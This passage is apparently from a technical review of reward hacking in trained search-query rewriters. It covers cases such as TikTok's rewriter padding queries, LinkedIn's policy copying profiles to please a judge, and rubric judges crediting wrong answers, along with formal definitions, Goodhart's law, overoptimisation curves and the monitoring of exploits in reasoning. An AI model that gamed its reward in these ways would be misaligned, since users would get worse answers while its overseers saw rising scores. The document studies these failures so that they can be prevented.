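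TikTok's video-search rewriter provides a well-documented case of reward hacking. Wen and colleagues at TikTok combined click data with the platform's relevance model, which scores how well a video matches a query. Leaving out some limits on its size, the original reward was

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the rewrite's average relevance score for videos that people tended to click, $S_{\text{neg}}$ is the average for videos they saw and ignored, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ is the average for random videos. If $S_{\text{pos}}$ rises by 10% and the others stay the same, the reward rises by about 12%.

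During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores when the rewritten question and a video share words, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones. The extra clauses therefore raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ more than $S_{\text{neg}}$. The relevance model also read only the first 30 tokens, so anything the rewriter added after that did not lower the reward.

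The reward kept rising throughout, so the team noticed the problem only because it also tracked the rewrites' length. It later trained two versions on the same week of data, one with a small length penalty and one without. Rewrites hit the 30-token limit 82% of the time without the penalty and 38% of the time with it.

The version with the penalty also had a higher $S_{\text{pos}}$, 0.394 against 0.374. So hedging wasn't the best way to earn the reward, but training without the penalty still produced it. The comparison doesn't show whether users got worse results, because it measured only the rewrites.

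Chatbots trained on users' reactions have developed similar behavior. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on a prediction of which replies would get a heart. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test. But people often left a heart when ending a conversation, and optimizing too strongly for hearts led to repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

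*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, describes a bias more relevant to rewriting. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. A reward like this would discourage a rewriter from asking users what they meant.

### Job searches copied from profiles

A judge model can provide a reward for every rewrite without waiting for a click. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one at LinkedIn, as described in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*. Their system generates a short job search from a member's profile, so there is no typed query to distort, but it still writes queries for a search engine, and training rewards the ones that score well.

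A good query keeps the member's role and perhaps their seniority or field. It leaves out employers, dates and other personal details that would stop it from finding new jobs. The training judge, Qwen3-8B, compares the query with the profile using a rubric (a list of written criteria) and gives a score from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to between −1 and +1. The reward doesn't depend on any search results, so the policy can exploit only the judge.

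An early, simpler rubric did not penalise copying. The policy learned to paste parts of the profile into its queries, which averaged 105.9 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the other versions. Under a better rubric, 82.7% of these same queries fell into the lowest tier. Copied text is at least accurate, which may be why the first rubric did not penalise it.

Besides improving the rubric, the team added a rule against copying. A query that contains six consecutive words from the profile, or a date range copied from it, gets a reward of −1 without being sent to the judge. An independent judge, Llama-3.3-70B, then graded the results. The table shows scores after training with four reinforcement learning methods, with the change from the starting model in brackets.

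| Training with the improved rubric | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.282 | 0.595 |
| GRPO, no copying rule | 0.374 (+0.092) | 0.559 (−0.036) |
| GRPO with the copying rule | 0.548 (+0.266) | 0.706 (+0.111) |
| REINFORCE++, no copying rule | 0.524 (+0.242) | 0.702 (+0.107) |
| RLOO, no copying rule | 0.525 (+0.243) | 0.688 (+0.093) |
| PPO, no copying rule | 0.389 (+0.107) | 0.612 (+0.017) |

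Without the copying rule, GRPO appeared to improve when scored by the training judge but got slightly worse when scored by the independent judge. The drop was 0.036, just over the 0.03 margin within which the team treats scores as tied.

Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's scaling step exaggerates the judge's mistakes. Suppose three of four sampled queries score 0, and a copied one wrongly scores 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the copied query gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had wrongly scored 1. RLOO compares each query with the average of the other three and doesn't divide, so the copied query's advantage would be 0.5 for the smaller mistake and 1 for the larger.

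This may not be the whole explanation. Even without the rule, GRPO's queries averaged only 17.1 characters, so very few could have contained six copied words. The rule may have helped by stopping copying early in training. The team's margin of error accounts for the choice of test profiles but not for variation between training runs, so the difference between the two runs may also be partly due to chance.

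### How far can a training judge be trusted?

With the copying rule, GRPO gained 0.266 according to the training judge and 0.111 according to the independent one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.4.

However, the two judges come from different model families and also used different rubrics. The independent judge's rubric has an extra criterion, which penalises overly general queries and refusals to name a role that the profile makes clear. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. It says the Llama judge behaves similarly with the training rubric, but doesn't show the data.

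The starting scores also affect the comparison. The independent judge gave the starting model 0.595 out of 1, which left 0.405 to gain, and training achieved 27% of that. The training judge gave it 0.282, which left 0.718 to gain, and training achieved 37% of that. Measured this way, the training judge's scores overstate the improvement by a factor of about 1.4. The difference in starting scores doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about whether GRPO without the rule had improved at all.

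*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubric.

At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three graders rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects, with no upward trend. Both judges used the same rubric, so the weak judge's mistakes must have caused much of the difference.

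A stronger judge did not fix a flawed rubric. Graders using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge, but graders without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

In about a fifth of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, a judge accepted text on the right general topic instead of the specific point required. A judge with that weakness might well approve "how to make crepe cake" for someone who wants to watch people eat it.

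*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found policies that learned to satisfy the training judge, though a stronger judge rated their responses no better. This doesn't always happen. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), including a rubric based on specialists' knowledge in the reward improved both document retrieval and the answers written from the documents. Two judges that didn't use the rubric, from different model families, also rated those answers higher.

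## When is a rewrite specification gaming?

TikTok's rewriter padded its queries and LinkedIn's copied out profiles, and their rewards rose for reasons that had little to do with helping anyone. ActiveQA's "What is name" questions look just as odd, yet some of them got better answers. Odd wording alone therefore doesn't show whether a rewriter is gaming its objective. That depends on which part of the system the rewriter exploited and whether the user ended up better off.

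### Two places for a flaw

A rewriter can exploit a flaw in the fixed system, $f$, or in the answer reward, $R$. Contriever's sensitivity to phrasing is a flaw in $f$, and it made "Being white and Latino" a far better query than the full question. LinkedIn's first rubric did not penalise copying, which was a flaw in $R$.

A rewrite can exploit $f$ without being specification gaming. The user usually sees only the answer, so an ugly query doesn't by itself lower true value, $U$. If the query gets a better answer because of a quirk of $f$, $U$ rises. If $R$ rises too, the increase reflects a real improvement, which is what the designers wanted.

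A rewrite is gaming in the strict sense only if it raises $R$ while $U$ stays level or falls. That can happen only if $R$ overrates the new answer compared with the old one, which is a flaw in $R$. If $R$ always equalled $U$, a rewriter could raise its score only by getting the user a better answer, so gaming would be impossible however bad the search engine was.

Some results of this test are surprising. The meaningless constant question that ActiveQA sometimes settled on isn't clearly gaming, because it earned reward only when BiDAF's answer shared words with the right one. The rewrite that made BiDAF stop after "alaska" isn't gaming either, since the user got a tidier answer, although its F1 rose far more than its usefulness did. For cases like Alaska, it helps to split the gain:

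$$\Delta R = \Delta U + \Delta (R-U)$$

The change in reward is the change in true value plus the change in the gap between reward and true value. Only the change in true value benefits the user.

### Why training picks the easier question

Suppose someone asks, "Which trains from Leeds to York take bikes on Sundays?" and a judge model scores the answers. Like the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tests, it sometimes accepts an answer that is merely on topic. The rewriter could clarify the question or replace it with an easier one, "Can you take a bike on trains from Leeds to York?" A full, confident answer to the easier question scores well but leaves out Sundays. All the numbers below are invented.

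| Query sent to $f$ | $R$ | $U$ | Gain in $R$ | True gain | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| Honest rewrite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Easier substitute | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

All of the reward gained by the honest rewrite reflects a real benefit to the user. The substitute gains three times as much reward but leaves the user worse off than no rewriting would.

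If GRPO samples one of each, the average reward is 0.63 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. The advantages are −1.07 for the original, −0.27 for the honest rewrite and +1.34 for the substitute. Training therefore makes the honest rewrite less probable, even though it is the best of the three for the user. Without the substitute, the honest rewrite's advantage would have been +1.

A rewriter that begins by choosing the three equally often has an average $R$ of 0.63 and an average $U$ of 0.48. Once it always chooses the substitute, $R$ rises to 0.80 and $U$ falls to 0.35, so designers who could see only $R$ would think training had gone well.

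A smaller error by the judge could have the same effect. The honest rewrite's $U$ is 0.25 higher, so training favours the substitute whenever the judge overrates it by more than 0.25.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_U(\pi)$ for its average true value. The proxy $R$ is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

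$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_U(\pi) > J_U(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true value. In the train example, switching from the honest rewrite to the substitute does this.

A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy leaves out the kitchen but never ranks a worse cleaning job above a better one. Likewise, if a shopper had three equally important requirements, a reward would have to check at least two of them to be unhackable.

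This safety disappears once policies can choose actions at random, as a rewriter built on a language model does. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

A proxy reward can rank every rewrite correctly and still be hackable, because it can get the sizes of the differences between them wrong. Suppose three rewrites have proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and true values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. A rewriter that always picks the middle one has an average reward of 0.50 and an average true value of 0.70. A rewriter that picks the best one 60% of the time and the worst one 40% of the time averages 0.56 on both, so its reward is higher but its true value is lower.

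A useful unhackable proxy can exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that excludes lists where every policy is a blend of the same two extremes.

This definition is too broad. It requires only that a harmful switch exists, whether or not training would ever make it, so nearly any practical reward for rewriting counts as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. A measure counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

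In one simulation, self-driving cars among human drivers earned reward for average traffic speed. With normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. True reward fell far below that of ordinary driving, and it also fell below the base policy's in the four other environments tested.

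*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines reward hacking more simply, as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The table applies the definitions to four invented rewriters. The original query again has an $R$ and $U$ of 0.50. For Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the base policy is to send the user's query unchanged.

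| Rewriter's behaviour | $R$ | $U$ | $R$ rises, $U$ doesn't | Biddulph and Carroll | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the question | 0.60 | 0.60 | No | No | No |
| Adds padding that the judge likes | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |
| Substitutes an easier question | 0.80 | 0.35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies the question | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | No | No |

They can also disagree about a rewriter that improves and then gets worse. If further training takes it from 0.60 on both measures to an $R$ of 0.80 and a $U$ of 0.55, that training has raised the proxy but left the user worse off. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this isn't hacking, because a $U$ of 0.55 is still higher than the original query would get. Their threshold suits a company deciding whether to use a rewriter, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop training one.

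### Goodhart's law and the overoptimisation curve

A hackable proxy may still do good for a while, and research on Goodhart's law examines how long that lasts. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail like this, and rewriters provide examples of each.

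The mildest is regressional. If $R$ is $U$ plus random noise, the rewrite with the highest $R$ will tend to have been lucky as well as good. When both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid R]=\mathbb{E}[U]+(R-\mathbb{E}[R])\,\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true value does, a rewrite that scores 0.20 above average is only about 0.10 better than average. The improvement is smaller than the score indicates, but choosing the higher-scoring rewrite still helps the user.

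In extremal Goodhart, a proxy that works for ordinary cases can fail for unusual ones, which optimisation tends to produce. For instance, TikTok's relevance model may have scored short queries well enough, but the rewriter gave it long lists of possible meanings.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to track. DeepRetrieval's reward on trivia questions made this possible, because a passage could count as a hit just for containing the word "two".

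The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, an agent finds a factor that affects the score but that the designers had assumed would stay constant. TikTok's rewriter fits that model quite well, with query length as the overlooked factor, though this doesn't require a plan to deceive.

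El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this to cases where the errors aren't independent of the goal. So a judge that is accurate on average can still be dangerous if it occasionally overrates an answer by a huge amount, because training will steer the rewriter towards those answers.

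Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising too far against a proxy reward. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

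They plotted this against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. One method samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For that method, and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

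The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things like the proxy's size, and larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 in the first formula. The gold score is 0.75 at $d=1$ (choosing from about 6 answers), peaks at 1 when $d=2$ (about 150 answers), and falls back to 0.75 at $d=3$ (about 22,000 answers). With these invented coefficients, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 would be no better than the one with the highest proxy score out of six.

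Later work has mostly extended the curve to more methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization in those methods and may have made it worse, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a length penalty alone.

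Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the data behind the proxy. If people (or a gold model) have compared $M$ pairs of answers, and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use up, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Extra optimisation stops helping once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, and more data raises that point only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the maximum gain by about 40%. The formula very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

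All these experiments optimised a model's own answers. In rewriting, the model's words pass through the fixed system before anything is scored, which could change the shape of the curve. The disagreement between LinkedIn's two judges suggests that something similar happens, but the comparison covers only the start and end of training. Gao and colleagues also note that their gold model supplied the labels, so their curve leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want. For a rewriter, that mismatch may well be the larger one, since a click or a reference answer is often weak evidence of intent.

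### If the answer is right, does the wording matter?

A defender of odd rewrites could reply that none of this matters when the system returns the reference answer, because a query is a message between two programs that nobody expects to read. Someone who asks which Utah Jazz player wore number 12 gets "John Stockton" and never learns that the rewrite omitted the number.

The defence is correct for that user. $R$ rose because the answer got better, so the rewrite wasn't gaming in the strict sense. But there are other reasons to care about the wording, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

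The best-supported concern is brittleness. Companies replace their search engines, and rewrites that suited the old one may fail on the new one. Cha and colleagues trained rewriters on several company search systems, then tested every rewriter on one that searches images of pages. The scores are NDCG@3, out of 100.

| Query sent to the image-based engine | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|
| Original question | 73.84 |
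| Rewrite, trained on this engine | 82.10 |
| Rewrite, trained on a keyword engine | 41.30 |
| Rewrite, trained on a dense engine | 42.29 |
| Rewrite, trained on a keyword and dense hybrid | 77.60 |

The rewriter trained on the keyword engine is the clearest case. It improved results by 9% on its own engine, but on this one it did 32.5 points worse than no rewriting. The rewriter trained on the dense engine had not helped on its own engine, so its low score here may only mean that it was a bad rewriter. The hybrid rewriter's result is puzzling, because it helped on this engine, which it was not trained on, but not on its own.

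Wen and colleagues found that their ACQO rewriters also did much worse with a different retrieval engine. They conclude that a query's quality depends on the retriever and may not match human intuition.

Other rewriters have worked better with systems they weren't trained on. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* reports that a rewriter trained on BM25 scored higher with two dense retrievers than with BM25 on one set of conversations, without retraining. That is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the dense retrievers may simply be better than BM25. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) has stronger evidence. Its rewriter rewords maths problems in many languages for a language model to solve, and it consistently improved the results of several models without being retrained for each. So brittleness is common but not inevitable, and it can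 affect honest rewrites too.

The system can also return a right answer for the wrong reason. The Utah Jazz retired number 12 for John Stockton and number 32 for Karl Malone. If the rewriter drops the number, questions about 12 and 32 become the same query, and a system that reads the same passages will answer both with the same name, which is right for at most one of them. In principle the rewriter would lose reward on the other question, but only if both questions appear in training. The evidence that rewrites succeed this way consists of individual examples, such as the Stockton question and one that kept its answer after losing the word "Broncos". Buck and colleagues didn't measure how many of ActiveQA's right answers were lucky in this way.

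The evidence for false confidence is less direct. Searching for a guess, such as "Drake", can turn up links that make an answer look better supported than it is, even when the guess is right. This risk follows from how evidence should be weighed, but Xiao and Yu's tests of wrong suggestions did not measure how much people trusted the answers.

The last problem is that when a rewrite isn't in plain English, it is harder to check whether it still asks the user's question. Reading the rewriter's reasoning may not help. Biddulph and Carroll set up tasks with known flaws in the reward. In one, a model earned reward for choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer whenever a hint pointed to it. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models that followed written instructions, which another program had revised to raise the same reward. Among models that exploited the flaws often,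 an AI monitor found the exploit described more consistently in the written instructions than in the trained models' reasoning.

None of the tasks involved rewriting queries, and the tricks they used were simple enough to carry out without any reasoning. But dropping a detail from a question is also a simple trick, so the result probably carries over to some extent.

### When copying counts as hacking

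Engineers who build rewriters sometimes use "reward hacking" for behaviour that leaves the question unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained earlier rewriters, including DeepRetrieval, and found that they tended to copy the user's query word for word. The search engine in these tests, a dense retriever called BGE, already did well with the original queries. Many sensible rewrites lowered the score, so copying was a safe way to earn a decent reward. Those rewrites may have scored worse because the retriever had trained on the same benchmarks and become sensitive to their phrasing.

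Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking and subtract a fixed penalty, $p$, from the reward of any exact copy:

$$R_{\text{final}}=\begin{cases}R_{\text{base}}-p & \text{if } q=q_0\\ R_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SAGE also changed the instructions to the model. An earlier method's instructions told it to keep any query it couldn't improve, while SAGE's encourage it to try alternatives. The model chooses one of five strategies, such as expanding a vague query or naming an ambiguous person more precisely. Two variants of the reward sharpen the training signal. SCS gives more credit to rewrites whose strategy did well on average, and CRS compares each rewrite with the typical score in its batch. The table shows NDCG@10 on HotpotQA and on NFCorpus, a medical collection. All the trained rewriters started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

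| Method | HotpotQA | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.6633 | 0.3677 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.6366 | 0.3527 |
| DeepRetrieval, retrained | 0.6681 | 0.3676 |
| SAGE, plain reward | 0.6894 | 0.3776 |
| SAGE, SCS | 0.6955 | 0.3967 |
| SAGE, CRS | 0.6918 | 0.4035 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 0.7118 | 0.3711 |

The copying rewriters were therefore missing better rewrites. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, the improvement came from bolder instructions rather than the penalty. With cautious instructions, the model changed 50.9% of queries and scored 0.671. With the bolder instructions alone, it changed 95.1% and scored 0.694. Adding a penalty of 0.02 (given as 0.05 in the paper's text) raised the share of changed queries to 99.8%, and the score fell to 0.692. That drop is too small to mean much, but Wang and colleagues accept that forcing a change may hurt when the original query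 was already the best one.

By the strict test, copying can't be gaming, because it leaves $R$, $U$ and the gap between them unchanged. It is better described as a failure to explore, in which training settles on a safe choice and misses better ones.

The penalty for copying can itself produce gaming. Suppose a copied query has an NDCG of 0.66 and a slightly worse rewrite has 0.63. A penalty of 0.05 lowers the copy's reward to 0.61, so training favours the rewrite, which earns 0.02 more reward even though its NDCG is 0.03 lower.

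SAGE's instructions also show that pushing a model to change the query can make the rewrite less faithful. SAGE tells the model not to insert assumed answers, but one of its examples changes "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" to "Where was Elon Musk, the CEO of SpaceX, born?" This adds a name the user didn't give. If SpaceX changes its chief executive and the rewriter doesn't know, the name will mislead the search, whereas the unchanged question would still be correct.

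Part of the disagreement is about what the designers wanted. If they wanted a program that improves queries, one that earns reward by copying the question unchanged is exploiting a loophole, and Wang and colleagues' label makes sense. But alignment researchers like Skalse, Laidlaw and Biddulph use the term for behavior that harms the true objective, and copying a question does no such harm. WeFair's designers, unlike SAGE's, rewarded their model for correctly leaving a query alone.

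## How does honest clarification differ from gaming?

Only an exact copy of the user's question is certain not to distort it. A good first step in judging any other rewrite is to ask where its new material came from.

### Where the new words come from

Some of the words a rewriter adds to a query come from the user, as when it adds "eating videos" to "crepe cake" based on the user's recent searches. Others are based on how the answering system behaves, as when ActiveQA repeated "state" for BiDAF. The rest are the rewriter's own guesses, such as naming Drake in a search for who wrote "God's Plan".

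A single rewrite can mix these. In the "God's Plan" passage, the encyclopedia style came from Contriever's tendencies, and the name Drake was the rewriter's guess.

*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which only the user can supply new details. The test uses 518 real requests to the Chinese search engine Baidu, with details such as a date or a place removed. One model asks questions about the vague query, a second answers them from the full query, and a third writes a new query without seeing the full one. Suppose the full query is "best universities for AI in Europe for master's study" and the vague one is "best universities for AI". If the only question is about region, the new query can mention Europe but not master's degrees.

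When the reply is "unknown", the rewriter must leave that detail unspecified, and it did so more than 98% of the time. A language model can therefore keep its guesses out of a query, at least when it is instructed to and is not rewarded for including them.

### Honesty towards the user

Odd wording in a search query deceives nobody, because the query is not a claim made to the user. The user can be deceived when the system presents the result as the answer to their question.

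The person who asked which trains from Leeds to York take bikes on Sundays will reasonably assume that the reply "Yes, you can take a bike" covers Sundays. The system could instead run the same search and reply that it found only the general rule. That reply may be no more useful, but the user knows what is missing and can ask again.

A rewriter can be honest in this sense and still game its reward. TikTok's rewriter gamed its reward by padding queries, but the padding made no false claim to viewers. A rewriter could also admit that it had answered an easier question and still be gaming, if the easier answer earned full reward.

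### Five tests

Five questions help to pick out faithful rewrites, though each gives the wrong result in some cases.

A rewrite passes the answer test if a correct answer to it would always answer the original question. Replacing the Sunday question with a general one about bikes fails. Requiring "always" excludes rewrites that work by luck, as when a query about the Utah Jazz left out the player's number but still returned the right name. The test is too strict, though, when a later step checks the results against the original request. When Taobao's rewriter drops "quiet" from a search for an air conditioner, a correct result for the shorter query could be very noisy, but the later check can still reject it.

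Another approach is to imagine showing the user the rewrite and asking whether they accept it. This acceptance test catches problems that only the user can judge, such as a rewrite that asks for the wrong kind of crepe cake video. It works less well for queries written for machines. For example, one medical search system repeats the user's query five times to keep the search close to their question, which most users would think was a mistake.

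A rewrite passes the support test if something the user said or did backs up every addition. Drake and the dairy-free crepe cake both fail, but "how to make crepe cake" passes because that user had watched recipe tutorials. Ren and colleagues used a stricter version to choose WeFair's training examples. At least two of three language models had to agree that the context linked the added detail to the current query, and an isolated mention or a broad past interest was not enough.

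One way to tell clarification from gaming is to try the rewritten question on another competent system or a person. A clearer question should help them too, while a trick that exploits one system's quirks usually won't. But this test wrongly rejects many honest rewrites that are adapted to a particular system. For example, keywords written for BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, may do badly on a retriever that works better with full questions, even if they are faithful to what the user asked.

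Finally, a tester could check whether the answer changes when the facts in the documents do, for example by replacing a songwriter's name throughout the documents and searching again. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from a model's memory rather than the documents. But this check would often miss the constant, meaningless question that Buck and colleagues saw during ActiveQA's training. BiDAF copies its answers from the snippets, so if they all said "Hawaii" instead of "Alaska", its answer would probably change too, even though it never received the original clue.

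An unchanged query passes all five tests, so the tests can't show whether a rewriter is useful. Wang and colleagues penalised this kind of copying in SAGE.

### Six examples

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| What the system did | Answer test | Acceptance test | Support test | Transfer test | Facts test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" | Probably passes | Probably fails | Passes | Probably fails | Probably passes |
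| Sent one meaningless question for every clue | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Often passes |
| Considered searching for "Dwyane Wade current team" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes for people and keyword search | Passes |
| Searched with a passage naming Drake as the writer of "God's Plan" | Passes only if the guess is right | Doubtful | Fails | Depends on the search engine | Doubtful |
| Changed "crepe cake" to "how to make crepe cake" | Fails | Fails | Passes on old history | Fails | Passes |
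| Asked the user which meaning they intended | Passes after the reply | Usually passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The Gandhi query looks far worse than the recipe search, but it probably keeps the question, while the recipe search loses it.

In its reasoning on the Dwyane Wade example, the rewriter trained by Yuan and colleagues rated "Dwyane Wade current team" as more likely to find the right results, but the query it sent left out "team". "Dwyane Wade current" could just as well be about his job or his home. The word "current" does allow for the facts to change. Wade retired in 2019, so a search that named one of his old teams would now mislead.

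The answer and acceptance tests come closest to the right overall verdict on these examples, but they require the tester to know what the user meant. Often only the user knows that, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them.

### When is a question worth asking?

Each question takes up the user's time, so researchers have started to put a price on asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model at Google with the reward

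$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\,n_{\text{questions}} - \beta\,n_{\text{words}}.$$

Accuracy is the token F1 of the final answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The model receives the query, the penalty for each question it asks, $\alpha$, and the penalty for each word in its answer, $\beta$. It can guess what the user meant, ask the user, or answer several possible meanings at once.

One of their queries is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose, using invented figures, that each team is equally likely to be the one meant, an answer about one team takes two words, and an answer covering both takes fourteen. The best choice then depends on the penalties.

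| Price of a question | Price of a word | Guess | Ask | Answer for both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 44 | **84** | 58 |
| 60 | 1 | 48 | 38 | **86** |
| 60 | 5 | **40** | 30 | 30 |

A lucky guess could beat all of these in a single conversation, since it gets full accuracy without the penalty for asking a question. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged the reward over all the possible meanings to find the best sequence of actions for each query, and trained the model on conversations that followed it. The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the size of the penalties, including sizes it had not seen in training. Models that were only given instructions did not, even when they reasoned about the penalties first.

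Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, used a fixed price. In their shopping scenes, a user might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. The average reward is

$$(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) - 0.1 \times \text{questions per episode},$$

so a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while one decisive question followed by the right answer earns 0.9. But 1,701 of the 2,483 test cases needed no question at all.

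BACE separates deciding whether to ask a question from writing it. A fixed language model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small trained program picks which to send. BACE asked the right number of questions more consistently than a model trained with GRPO.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded both the timing and the content of questions. A model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward for a question grows with

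$$\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without reply}).$$

The model also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query. The method, CIGAsk, was tested on 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. One question asks for an operating loss without saying which of two years it means. All the versions in the table use the same seven-billion-parameter model.

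| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Instructed to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained on examples only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

CIGAsk asks for clarification on 26% of clear queries. Because only 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous, it would interrupt people unnecessarily more often than it would help them. Out of 100 queries, about 14 would get a useful clarifying question, and about 22 would get one even though they were already clear.

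A relevant question can also turn out to be useless. In Huang and colleagues' test, the search recovered 19.4% of key facts without questions, 22.5% to 26.5% after one question, depending on which of seven models asked it, and 26.2% to 28.3% after three. But when a model asked only one question, the reply was "unknown" 60% to 70% of the time. Questions about region got that reply most often, 75% to 87% of the time, although one model asked them about half the time.

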